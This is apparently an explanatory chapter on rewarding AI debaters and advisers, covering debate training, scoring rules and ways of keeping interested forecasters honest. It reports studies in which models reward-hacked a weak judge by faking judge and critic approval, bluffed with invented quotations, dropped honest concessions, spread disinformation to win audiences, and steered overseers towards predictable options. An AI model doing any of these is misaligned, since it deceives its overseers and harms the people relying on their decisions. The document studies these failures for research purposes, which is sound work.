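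A critic trained to earn a reward whenever the judge rejects a solution gains as much by discrediting a correct solution as by exposing a wrong one. It may learn to condemn every solution forcefully. It may also agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its last turn, when the proposer can no longer reply. A weak judge will then reject correct solutions more and more often.

The proposer can still improve under these conditions. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are poor, but the proposer is four times as likely to be rewarded for a correct solution as for a wrong one. A developer who wants better solutions might accept such a judge, since the finished model can answer without a debate. But a hospital committee that relied on the verdict would reject most good proposals. A developer could penalise critics for objections that the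 proposer shows to be false, or have both sides make their final statements at the same time, though critics might then learn other tricks.

### Winning over an audience

Outside formal debates, a model's reward may come from customers, voters or readers who have no reason to check every claim. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for simulated audiences in three settings and measured the models' success and misbehaviour.

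| Setting | Gain with the audience | Increase in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less truthful in the process. These figures don't measure how often the audiences made the wrong choice. They are also relative changes, so even the behaviour that increased most could still be rare. If one post in 100 had contained disinformation before, an increase of 188.6% would make it about three in 100.

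The deception appeared even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Lind and colleagues' nonpartisan law students followed a similar instruction, but El and Zou's models were rewarded for pleasing the audience, which could conflict with it.

It is less clear whether ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, claimed that it can. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports errors in the experiment and argues that they are serious enough to threaten the conclusion, but it gives only partial evidence that correcting them would reverse the finding.

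## One model trained on a judge's verdict and on checked answers

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment comparing rewards based on a judge's verdict with rewards based on correct answers. They trained the same model under each reward, on the same mathematics problems. Every problem had a known answer, so they could measure how often the model was right even under rewards that never used the answer.

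The method is meant for tasks without an answer key. No program can test whether writing is good or whether code will be easy to maintain. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to grade quickly. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation during training.

### Solver, critic and judge

One model, similar in ability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the solver and its critic, and reasons in private before it writes. Both roles use the same parameters, so training in one can affect the other.

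The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose parameters stay frozen, so it can't learn from its mistakes. It decides whether the solver's final answer is correct, without a calculator, a search engine or the ability to run code. The solver's reward r is the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

The finished solver answers without a debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They therefore accept a critic that lies, as long as the solver's answers improve. The critic gains nothing by agreeing with a solution, unlike the one that Elasky and colleagues used.

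A hospital committee could use debate in the same way, by choosing an adviser trained against a critic and then consulting it alone. The committee would need good advice from the adviser but wouldn't have to judge any debates itself.

### Three rewards for the solver

The table shows the highest accuracy under each reward on validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Solver's reward | Peak validation accuracy |
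|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with an opposing critic | 74.7% |
| Match with the known answer | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key raises the peak by 4.7 percentage points. Adding a critic, without using the key, raises it by 2.1 points, about 45% as much.

That percentage is sensitive to small errors. If the debate peak were one point lower, the critic would have closed 23% of the gap, and if it were one point higher, 66%. The researchers ran the judge-only training three times and debate four times, but trained on checked answers only once. They put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, when attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail.

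The judge-only and checked-answer arms give the cleanest comparison between rewarding the verdict and rewarding correctness, because each has one player and only the reward differs. The debate arm also adds a critic, and nobody tested what a critic would contribute to a solver trained on checked answers. Debate training also took more steps to reach its peak and used only half of each training batch to improve the solver's solutions.

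The 77.3% result is for a right-or-wrong reward, which left Damani and colleagues' model badly overconfident. That result doesn't show how a solver rewarded by a proper scoring rule would have done.

### When the judge stops being reliable

With no critic, the solver's reward rose throughout training, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring than by doing the task better.

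The solver's main trick was to write comments as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes claimed the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding to it. There are nine letters, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The solver had to find how many different orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. It answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come first. The correct answer is 704, which also counts the cases where the secretary has already typed letter 9 or receives it later in the afternoon. The solver included invented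 approval from a critic and a judge in its solution, and the real judge accepted the solution.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when a judge is always right and around 0 when its verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of every 100 solutions are correct, both early and late in training, but the solver learns to make wrong ones more convincing:

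| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The reward has risen by almost a third while accuracy hasn't changed. Early on, a correct solution earns 0.60 more than a wrong one on average. Later it earns only 0.07 more, so the reward does little to push the solver towards correct answers, and the gain from any new trick can easily outweigh that difference.

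With an opposing critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. The solver's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the peak was also higher, but they suspect that a reliable judge lets the solver keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion earns more reward.

This steadiness matters more than the extra 2.1 points at the peak. The researchers could find the judge-only peak of 72.6% because they had the answers. A developer without them would see only the rising reward, so they would need luck to stop at the peak and might keep training long after accuracy had started to fall. With debate training, a developer who stopped late would lose much less accuracy.

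Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than before. When the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

Preliminary debates with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone, and neither did debates that allowed a draw. So the benefit seems to come from training the critic alongside the solver, rather than from a second opinion. A critic that doesn't learn keeps the same blind spots, which the solver can learn to exploit just as it exploits the judge's.

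### What the critic learned to do

The standard instructions told the critic that its first duty was to the truth. If the solution was correct, it was supposed to confirm this and stop. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later on. Other instructions told it to always argue against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both sets of instructions.

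The reward explains this. The critic earns 0 if it concedes and all eight votes go to the solver, but 0.125 if it finds a quibble that changes one vote. The trained critic often complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes, but they sometimes earned a fraction of the reward.

The critic also found real mistakes. In one debate, the solver minimised an expression using a value its variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out within its 100-word limit, and the judge checked the point and ruled against the solver. In another debate, the solver correctly found both solutions to a logarithmic equation and ruled out a special case. The critic claimed that the treatment of this case was contradictory, but the judge reworked the algebra and accepted the answer.

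Debate worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with similar results, and let the critic reason privately for as long as it needed. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. The solver's accuracy collapsed, because a solver that loses whatever it writes gets no guidance about which answers are right.

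The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. A word limit is one such rule, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

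When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic started bluffing regularly. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Unlike the marked quotations in Michael and colleagues' experiment, these quotations weren't hard evidence, and the judge was too weak to check them against the solution.

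The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when it saw both a critique and the solver's reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. When the solver could reply, its accuracy came close to what it achieved under the standard judge, although its replies contained accusations and words in all capitals. In preliminary tests, replies did not help the standard judge, because a single critique was enough to keep it reliable.

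### Instructions that conflict with the reward

The concessions disappeared because the reward worked against the instruction to be honest. The researchers also tested whether the reward could override instructions to be dishonest. They told the solver to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training the solver complied, though it sometimes mentioned in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong.

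By late in training, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, both with and without a critic, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. Getting the answer right was apparently an easier way to win votes than hiding a mistake. Without a critic, however, the solver spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, then started exploiting the judge as usual.

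They also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Training didn't stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge believed many of them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

Rewarding the model for the judge's verdict therefore overrode dishonest instructions only where honesty won more votes. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in earlier training.

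### Whether the two players stayed opposed

The win rate can stay steady whether the solver and critic are both still improving or have both stopped. The researchers therefore matched solvers from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages.

Later solvers did better against the same critic until training was about 40% complete, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. Neither side improved consistently after those points, and there was no sign that the two were repeatedly relearning old tactics to beat each other's latest ones.

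Constant-sum rewards guarantee opposition only if both players are trying to win. A model that already had some other goal could play both roles and cooperate with itself to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose starting with models that don't yet collude, so that training can reward each side for exposing the other from the beginning. They suggest training a model this way before relying on its debates to catch bad behaviour after release. A hospital that bought two copies of a model without this training and told them to disagree would skip that step.

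### A critic rewarded for a true verdict

The critic stopped improving early, and the researchers wanted to know whether it lacked the ability to do better. They froze the solver, using solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic. This time its reward depended on whether each solution was actually correct.

They tried two such rewards. The first rewarded the critic for classifying the solution correctly, regardless of the judge's verdict. The second rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. The table compares these with the original reward, which was based on the judge's verdict, in cases where the critic has classified the solution correctly and all the judge's votes agree.

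| Solution | Judge's verdict | Verdict pay | Pay for classifying | Pay for convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Rejects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pay for classifying is accuracy pay, since the judge's verdict doesn't affect it. Pay for convincing combines accuracy pay with verdict pay, because the critic earns nothing unless the judge reaches the correct verdict. It resembles the shared score that pays advisers when the committee's own forecast is accurate.

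The critic learned to classify solutions accurately and did reasonably well on new problems, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. The two rewards measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the model evidently could recognise a correct solution. The critic that stopped conceding when it was rewarded by the verdict may therefore have been withholding a judgement it could have made.

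Kenton and colleagues suggest that progress may be slow because the judge's first opinion is too hard to change or because the judge's verdicts are too noisy to learn from. Suppose a truthful critique raises the chance of a true verdict from 60% to 70%. If each attempt gets one verdict, the difference in average reward reaches twice its standard error only after about 180 attempts with such a critique and 180 without. The reward for classifying is always 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

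Persuasion is also hard because the judge rules only on the final answer. A critic can show that a step in a solution is wrong without showing that the answer is wrong, since a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. The judge may then have to solve the whole problem itself, which is much harder than checking one step. In every pairing described in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but only some judges became more accurate as a result.

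An adviser to the hospital committee may likewise know something without being able to convey it. B might know from the records that A's report is sound and still fail to reassure a sceptical committee. If B were paid only when the committee decided correctly, it would go unpaid when the committee stubbornly rejected its sound advice. Paying B for a correct assessment avoids this, but gives B no reason to explain the assessment well.

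### Practice problems and new ones

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the solver can reason for longer but has no files to search. The experiment can therefore show how a reward affects reasoning and presentation, but not which reward would make an adviser search harder for outside evidence. The solver also can't hide a document from the critic, because both see the same problem.

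The gap between the rewards on training and validation problems was much larger with checked answers than with the judge, with or without a critic. When the researchers trained on a random fifth of the problems using checked answers, the training reward rose faster, but the validation reward ended up lower and the gap widened a great deal. The gap widened only a little with the judge alone.

This doesn't mean that verdict pay teaches better mathematics, because the judge-only solver's accuracy on new problems was also lower when it had fewer problems to learn from. Kenton and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation, though they plan to study the question further. A judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one problem to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics. For example, a solver that has learned to impersonate the judge can do so on a problem about letters or one about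 logarithms.

So a small gap between a model's scores on its training problems and on new ones can be a warning. If the same judge scores both, the high scores could carry over because the model learned mathematics or because it learned how to fool that judge. To tell which, a developer would need some problems with known answers or a judge with different weaknesses.

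## Advisers scored on outcomes that their own advice decides

The mathematics problems in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had the same correct answers whatever the judge decided. Paying advisers for accuracy is harder when they advise on what to do, because the overseer sees only the result of the option it chooses. An adviser can then raise its score by steering the overseer towards an option whose result is easy to predict.

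### Why the adviser prefers the predictable option

Suppose the hospital committee wants avoidable deaths to fall next year. The chance of a fall is 0.5 if the committee expands the tool and 0.1 if it withdraws the tool. An adviser forecasts this chance for each option, and the committee takes the option with the higher forecast. A year later, it pays the adviser according to the Brier score for that forecast.

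If the adviser is honest, the committee expands the tool and the adviser's expected score is 0.75. If the adviser instead claims that expansion has only a 0.05 chance of success, the committee withdraws the tool and the adviser's expected score is 0.91. Its forecast for withdrawal is honest, and only that forecast will be checked, but its false claim about expansion has cut the chance of fewer deaths from 0.5 to 0.1.

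The adviser also loses its reason to search. In the first Brier score example, a search that was equally likely to move a belief from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 raised the expected score by 0.16. Here, the adviser can expect 0.91 by recommending withdrawal without searching at all. A search about expansion couldn't raise that score, because a forecast of 0.9 or 0.1 also has an expected score of 0.91.

Paying advisers for improving on an earlier forecast creates a different temptation, which is to steer the client toward the option whose forecast they can correct. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports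 this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns money for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem for a single adviser if the overseer always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the overseer can use it without saying which outcomes it prefers.

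The problem disappears if the overseer can score the adviser on something the overseer's decision doesn't affect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests scoring a recommendation by how valuable it would have been given an independently observed outcome, whether or not the overseer followed it. The committee could use the clinical review of the past year, but results from the current wards may be a poor guide to how the tool would work on new ones.

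### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues propose that the overseer give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the score for the chosen option by that option's chance. Suppose the committee takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. After an honest forecast, it divides the adviser's Brier score by 0.95 if it expands the tool and by 0.05 if it withdraws the tool.

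The honest adviser now expects 0.75 for its forecast about expansion and 0.91 for its forecast about withdrawal, or 1.66 in total. If it claims that expansion has a 0.05 chance, the first figure falls to 0.55 and the second stays the same. The adviser gains nothing by changing the decision, because the division cancels out each option's probability of being chosen. A search about either option is again worth its full value, even if the committee will probably choose the other one.

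Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have a positive probability of being chosen for honesty to be the single best report and for the adviser's expected score not to depend on how the overseer chooses. They assume advisers care only about their expected score and have no preference between the options. The adviser doesn't need to know the probabilities beforehand, only that none will be zero.

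To keep the adviser honest, the committee sometimes has to take the worse option, which in the example lowers the average chance of fewer deaths by 0.02. It also occasionally owes the adviser a large payment. If it withdraws the tool and deaths don't fall, an honest adviser receives 19.8. Reducing the chance of taking the worse option to one in a thousand would raise the largest possible payment to 1,000.

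Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probability of choosing each option. Training a model also takes a lot of data when some options are rarely chosen. If the committee's software chose withdrawal once in a thousand attempts, the developer would need about a million attempts to score a thousand forecasts about it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same division to software agents that learn from repeated decisions.

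Choosing at random doesn't set the advisers against each other. If the committee scores A and B separately, A's expected pay depends on A's own forecasts, and A has no stake in whether B changes the decision.

### Shares in the result

The committee could instead ask for a recommendation and give the adviser a stake in its success. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends an option and predicts its result, and an overseer who always follows the recommendation. They show that any scoring rule that makes honesty the adviser's best strategy, whatever the adviser believes, must in effect give or sell the adviser shares in the overseer's outcome.

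Let y be 1 if deaths fall and 0 if they don't, and let p be the adviser's forecast for the option it recommends. One suitable payment is

y − (p − y)².

Damani and colleagues used this reward for a language model's answers and confidence. An adviser would get the same payment by buying 2p shares for a total of p², if each share paid 1 when deaths fell. The price rises as the adviser buys more, so the adviser stops when the next share would cost as much as it expects that share to pay, and the number it buys reveals its forecast.

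An honest adviser expects to receive p², which is 0.25 for recommending expansion and 0.01 for recommending withdrawal, so it recommends expansion. The search that moves its belief about expansion to 0.9 or 0.1 is again worth 0.16. A fixed number of free shares would make that search worthless, because expansion would still be at least as good as withdrawal whatever the search found, and its chance of success would average 0.5 with or without the search.

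The adviser may have to pay up to 1 if its recommendation fails. If the adviser can't afford this, the committee must add a fixed fee. The committee must also be able to say how much it values each result. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the overseer wants or its ability to report honestly.

The shares also reveal only the average value of the recommended option. Suppose the tool either is certain to prevent five deaths or has an equal chance of preventing ten or none. If the committee values each life equally, the shares are worth the same in both cases, and the adviser gains nothing by saying which is true. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper rule can also reward the adviser for revealing this. Any such reward would give it a reason to recommend options with more predictable results.

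Papireddygari and Waggoner point out that this overseer knows nothing about the adviser's likely beliefs, so the rule has to work whatever the adviser believes. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an overseer who also never learns what information was available or what it cost. They look for the payment scheme that limits how much worse the overseer can do than if it had known.

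With several advisers, Oesterheld and Conitzer's result rules out letting any of them profit from the project's failure. For example, B couldn't hold a bet against expansion, because it might then recommend expansion to win the bet. All the advisers want the committee to succeed, so their interests are no longer opposed. But as with the shared score, each may leave the searching to the others.

This restriction applies when any adviser's information could change the decision. If A can prove which option is best and the committee will follow A whatever B says, B cannot influence the decision, so the committee can safely pay B a Brier score for predicting the result.

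### Forecasters who compete on accuracy

Hudson's scheme pays each of at least two forecasters its own Brier score minus the average of the others' scores. Only forecasts for the chosen option count. This removes the reward for steering the committee towards a predictable option, because doing so would raise every forecaster's Brier score equally and leave their pay unchanged.

Suppose the committee uses the more favourable forecast for each option. If A understates the forecast for expansion at 0.05 and B honestly says 0.5, the committee expands the tool and A expects to lose 0.20 to B. If both say 0.05, the committee withdraws the tool and each expects to earn 0. But either could earn 0.20 by switching to 0.5, so their agreement to mislead the committee isn't stable. Overstating the forecast for withdrawal also fails, because an honest rival would profit from the error.

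Hudson proves that, under this decision rule, the committee takes its preferred option and both forecasters report honestly about it in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other options, but they may have no incentive to be honest about them either. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

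The committee may prefer to average the forecasts instead of trusting the most favourable one. With two forecasters, Hudson's result still holds if the committee maximises an average value, such as the expected number of lives saved. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to expose the others. The result then holds only if the forecasters can change their reports together or the committee occasionally leaves one out at random. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores can provide these guarantees.

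The options have to be specific enough. If "expand" could mean expanding with or without extra staff training, a forecast might influence which version the hospital chooses. Hudson shows that the committee can divide the options into more specific ones and repeatedly compare two halves of the list. It could search 1,024 versions in ten comparisons without giving the forecasters a new reason to lie.

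The assumption that the forecasters know the same facts matters more. Suppose A and B both give expansion a 0.5 chance, but A has found evidence that withdrawal has a 0.45 chance, while B still says 0.1. If A is honest, the committee expands the tool and A expects a score of 0. If A claims that withdrawal has a 0.51 chance, a committee that uses the more favourable forecast for each option will withdraw the tool, and A expects to beat B by 0.12. A gains by leading the committee to the worse option because A knows more than B about that option.

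Hudson can make advisers opponents, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer, because Hudson's theorem assumes that no adviser has private information. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result allows each adviser to have private information that could support any conclusion. Because Hudson's advisers already know everything relevant, the theorem can't show that the scheme rewards them for seeking information.

Hudson tested the scheme on a small artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated overseer usually chose actions that looked valuable under the forecasts. The training procedure deliberately let the forecaster learn how its predictions affected the choice. Under an ordinary score, the forecaster became more accurate about the actions the overseer chose but less accurate across all eight actions, and the overseer's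 results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept improving.

In one version, the model competed against an identical copy. In another, the researcher randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two different forecasts. The second version removed previously learned manipulation faster than training in which the forecasts couldn't affect the choice. This is some evidence that the forecasters don't have to agree exactly, but the problem was much simpler than one involving a hospital's records.

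A developer might avoid the problem during training by using only past cases, where a new forecast can't change what happened. Hudson warns that a model trained this way could still start manipulating decisions once it was in use and detected that it could influence them.

### Cancelling a stake in the decision

The advisers so far have cared only about their scores. Suppose instead that the tool's manufacturer will give the adviser $10,000 if the committee expands the tool. The committee will expand it if the adviser puts the chance of a favourable clinical review at 0.6 or more. The review happens either way, so the committee can always check the forecast.

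An adviser whose belief q is below 0.6 can get the bonus by saying 0.6. If the committee pays K times the Brier score, this lie costs the adviser K(0.6 − q)². The adviser lies if that is less than $10,000. The table shows how close q must be to 0.6 for the lie to pay.

| Most the committee pays for accuracy | The adviser lies if its belief is below 0.6 by less than |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.20 |
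| $1 million | 0.10 |
| $100 million | 0.01 |

To keep lies within 0.10 of the threshold, the committee must offer 100 times the bonus. Halving that distance would take four times as much, and no finite payment would reduce it to zero. But lies close to the threshold do less harm, because the committee is nearly indifferent between its options there.

Cancelling the bonus is much cheaper than outweighing it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes deducting from the adviser's score whatever it gains from the decision. If the committee can't fine the adviser, it can instead pay the adviser $10,000 whenever it doesn't expand the tool. The adviser then gets $10,000 either way, so even a small Brier payment makes honesty strictly better for it.

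Boutilier proves that any rule that keeps an interested adviser honest must include this correction. The result applies when the overseer knows the adviser's stake and the overseer's decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. To ensure that the adviser takes part, whatever it expects the committee to do without its advice, the overseer may have to pay up to the largest difference in the adviser's gain between any two decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends advisers whose interests are small or close to the overseer's own.

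The correction also works approximately when the overseer knows the stake only roughly. If the committee adds $10,000 but the manufacturer is really offering $12,000, the adviser can still gain $2,000 by lying. A maximum Brier payment of $200,000 would then keep lies within 0.10 of the threshold, compared with $1 million without the correction. Boutilier points out that the overseer can save more by using a score that curves most sharply near the threshold, since lies elsewhere don't change the decision.

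Keeping the threshold secret weakens the temptation to lie but doesn't remove it, because an adviser who can guess where the threshold is may still exaggerate. The size of an AI adviser's stake may be even harder to guess, since a developer can read a bonus in a contract but may not know what preferences training has left in a model.

If B works for a rival supplier and earns money when the committee withdraws the tool, the committee can cancel B's stake too. Cancelling both stakes makes A and B more honest forecasters, but it also ends their opposition, which gave each a reason to look for what the other left out.

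### Stakes the overseer can only limit

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) ask what an overseer can achieve when it knows only a limit on the advisers' total stake. They also consider decisions that change gradually with the forecast. Suppose the hospital's spending on the tool will be $2 million times the forecast, and one adviser secretly earns one cent per dollar spent. The committee pays the adviser up to $100,000 under the Brier score.

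If the adviser raises its forecast by d, it gains $20,000 × d from the spending and loses $100,000 × d² in accuracy pay. It earns the most by adding 0.1, which raises the hospital's spending by $200,000. Doubling the accuracy pay halves this increase. If the hospital instead spent $4 million times the forecast, the adviser would exaggerate twice as much and the same exaggeration would add twice as much spending, so the total increase would be four times as large.

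Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget can rule out manipulation for every possible set of beliefs. For a decision based on the average forecast, the worst distortion is at least about

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the limit on the advisers' total stake, β is the total budget for accuracy pay, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average forecast, and n is the number of advisers. They leave out constants and slowly growing factors here. Their own payment scheme comes close to this limit by making accuracy pay strongest where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast.

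Splitting the same total stake and accuracy budget among ten advisers cuts the extra spending in the example from $200,000 to $20,000, but it also weakens each adviser's incentive to search. Each now earns at most $10,000 for accuracy, so the search that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 is worth only $1,600 to each adviser instead of $16,000. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that smaller payments may reduce effort, though their model doesn't include this effect. Adding advisers doesn't reduce the distortion if each one brings its own one-cent stake, because the total stake then grows with their number.

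A stake that comes from a bribe is easier to remove, because the briber may decide it isn't worth paying. Suppose the manufacturer earns ten cents for every dollar the hospital spends and offers the adviser a fixed share of those earnings. An honest forecast of 0.5 would already lead the hospital to spend $1 million, so the manufacturer must pay the bribe on that million as well as on any increase. With one adviser and the Brier score, no bribe is worth paying once the maximum accuracy payment reaches $200,000. This protection fails if the manufacturer knows what the hospital would otherwise spend and can pay the adviser only for spending above that amount.

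### When the check is noisy, late or rare

The committee may have to pay an adviser before anyone knows whether the advice was right. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) gives the example of a consultant who predicts a new product's profits years ahead. The company can base the consultant's pay only on early evidence, such as sales or customer satisfaction.

For a yes-or-no question, Xia finds that even slightly informative early evidence is enough to encourage whatever research the adviser can feasibly do. But the cost of doing so can grow without limit as the evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose the adviser starts with a belief of 0.5, and one search costs 0.10 and gives a sign that is right 80% of the time. The committee pays the adviser if its prediction matches an early audit. The table shows the smallest payment that makes the search worthwhile.

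| How often the audit is right | Payment for a match | Expected payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 55% | 3.33 | 1.77 | 1.67 |

When the audit is less reliable, the search leads the adviser to the truth just as often, but the adviser is rewarded for this less consistently. Audit noise weakens the incentive to search even more under the Brier score. An audit that is right 70% of the time reduces the value of the search from 0.09 to 0.0144, because the adviser's finding changes its forecast of the audit much less than it changes its belief about the tool.

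One piece of early evidence can be better than another for judging advisers without being more informative for every purpose. Xia compares two tests. The first gives a favourable result in 70% of good cases and 30% of bad ones, and the second in 50% of good cases and 20% of bad ones. A favourable result from the second test is slightly stronger evidence, but the first test always makes it cheaper to reward research. A test's value for judging advisers depends on how differently its two possible results bear on the question.

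Xia assumes that the adviser's errors are unrelated to errors in the early evidence. This may not hold if the adviser can study how the audit works. If auditors tend to approve tools that nurses like, an adviser may earn more by learning what the nurses think than by finding out whether the tool prevents deaths.

The committee could avoid this by waiting for the full review, but an adviser may care less about money it will receive years later. If it values a later payment half as much as an immediate one, paying for a right guess after the full review makes searching worth 0.15 of the payment, while paying now for a match with the 70% audit makes it worth 0.12. The early audit gives the stronger incentive only if the adviser values a later payment less than 40% as much as an immediate one.

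Rare checks can also lead advisers to neglect some questions. Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will spend more time on those. The teaching assistant can correct this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that chance.

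If the committee checks most forecasts about deaths but only a tenth of those about nurses' workload, the adviser will likewise concentrate on deaths. As with random audits, the committee can correct this by paying ten times as much for each workload forecast it checks, but not if it caps payments at the usual maximum of 1.
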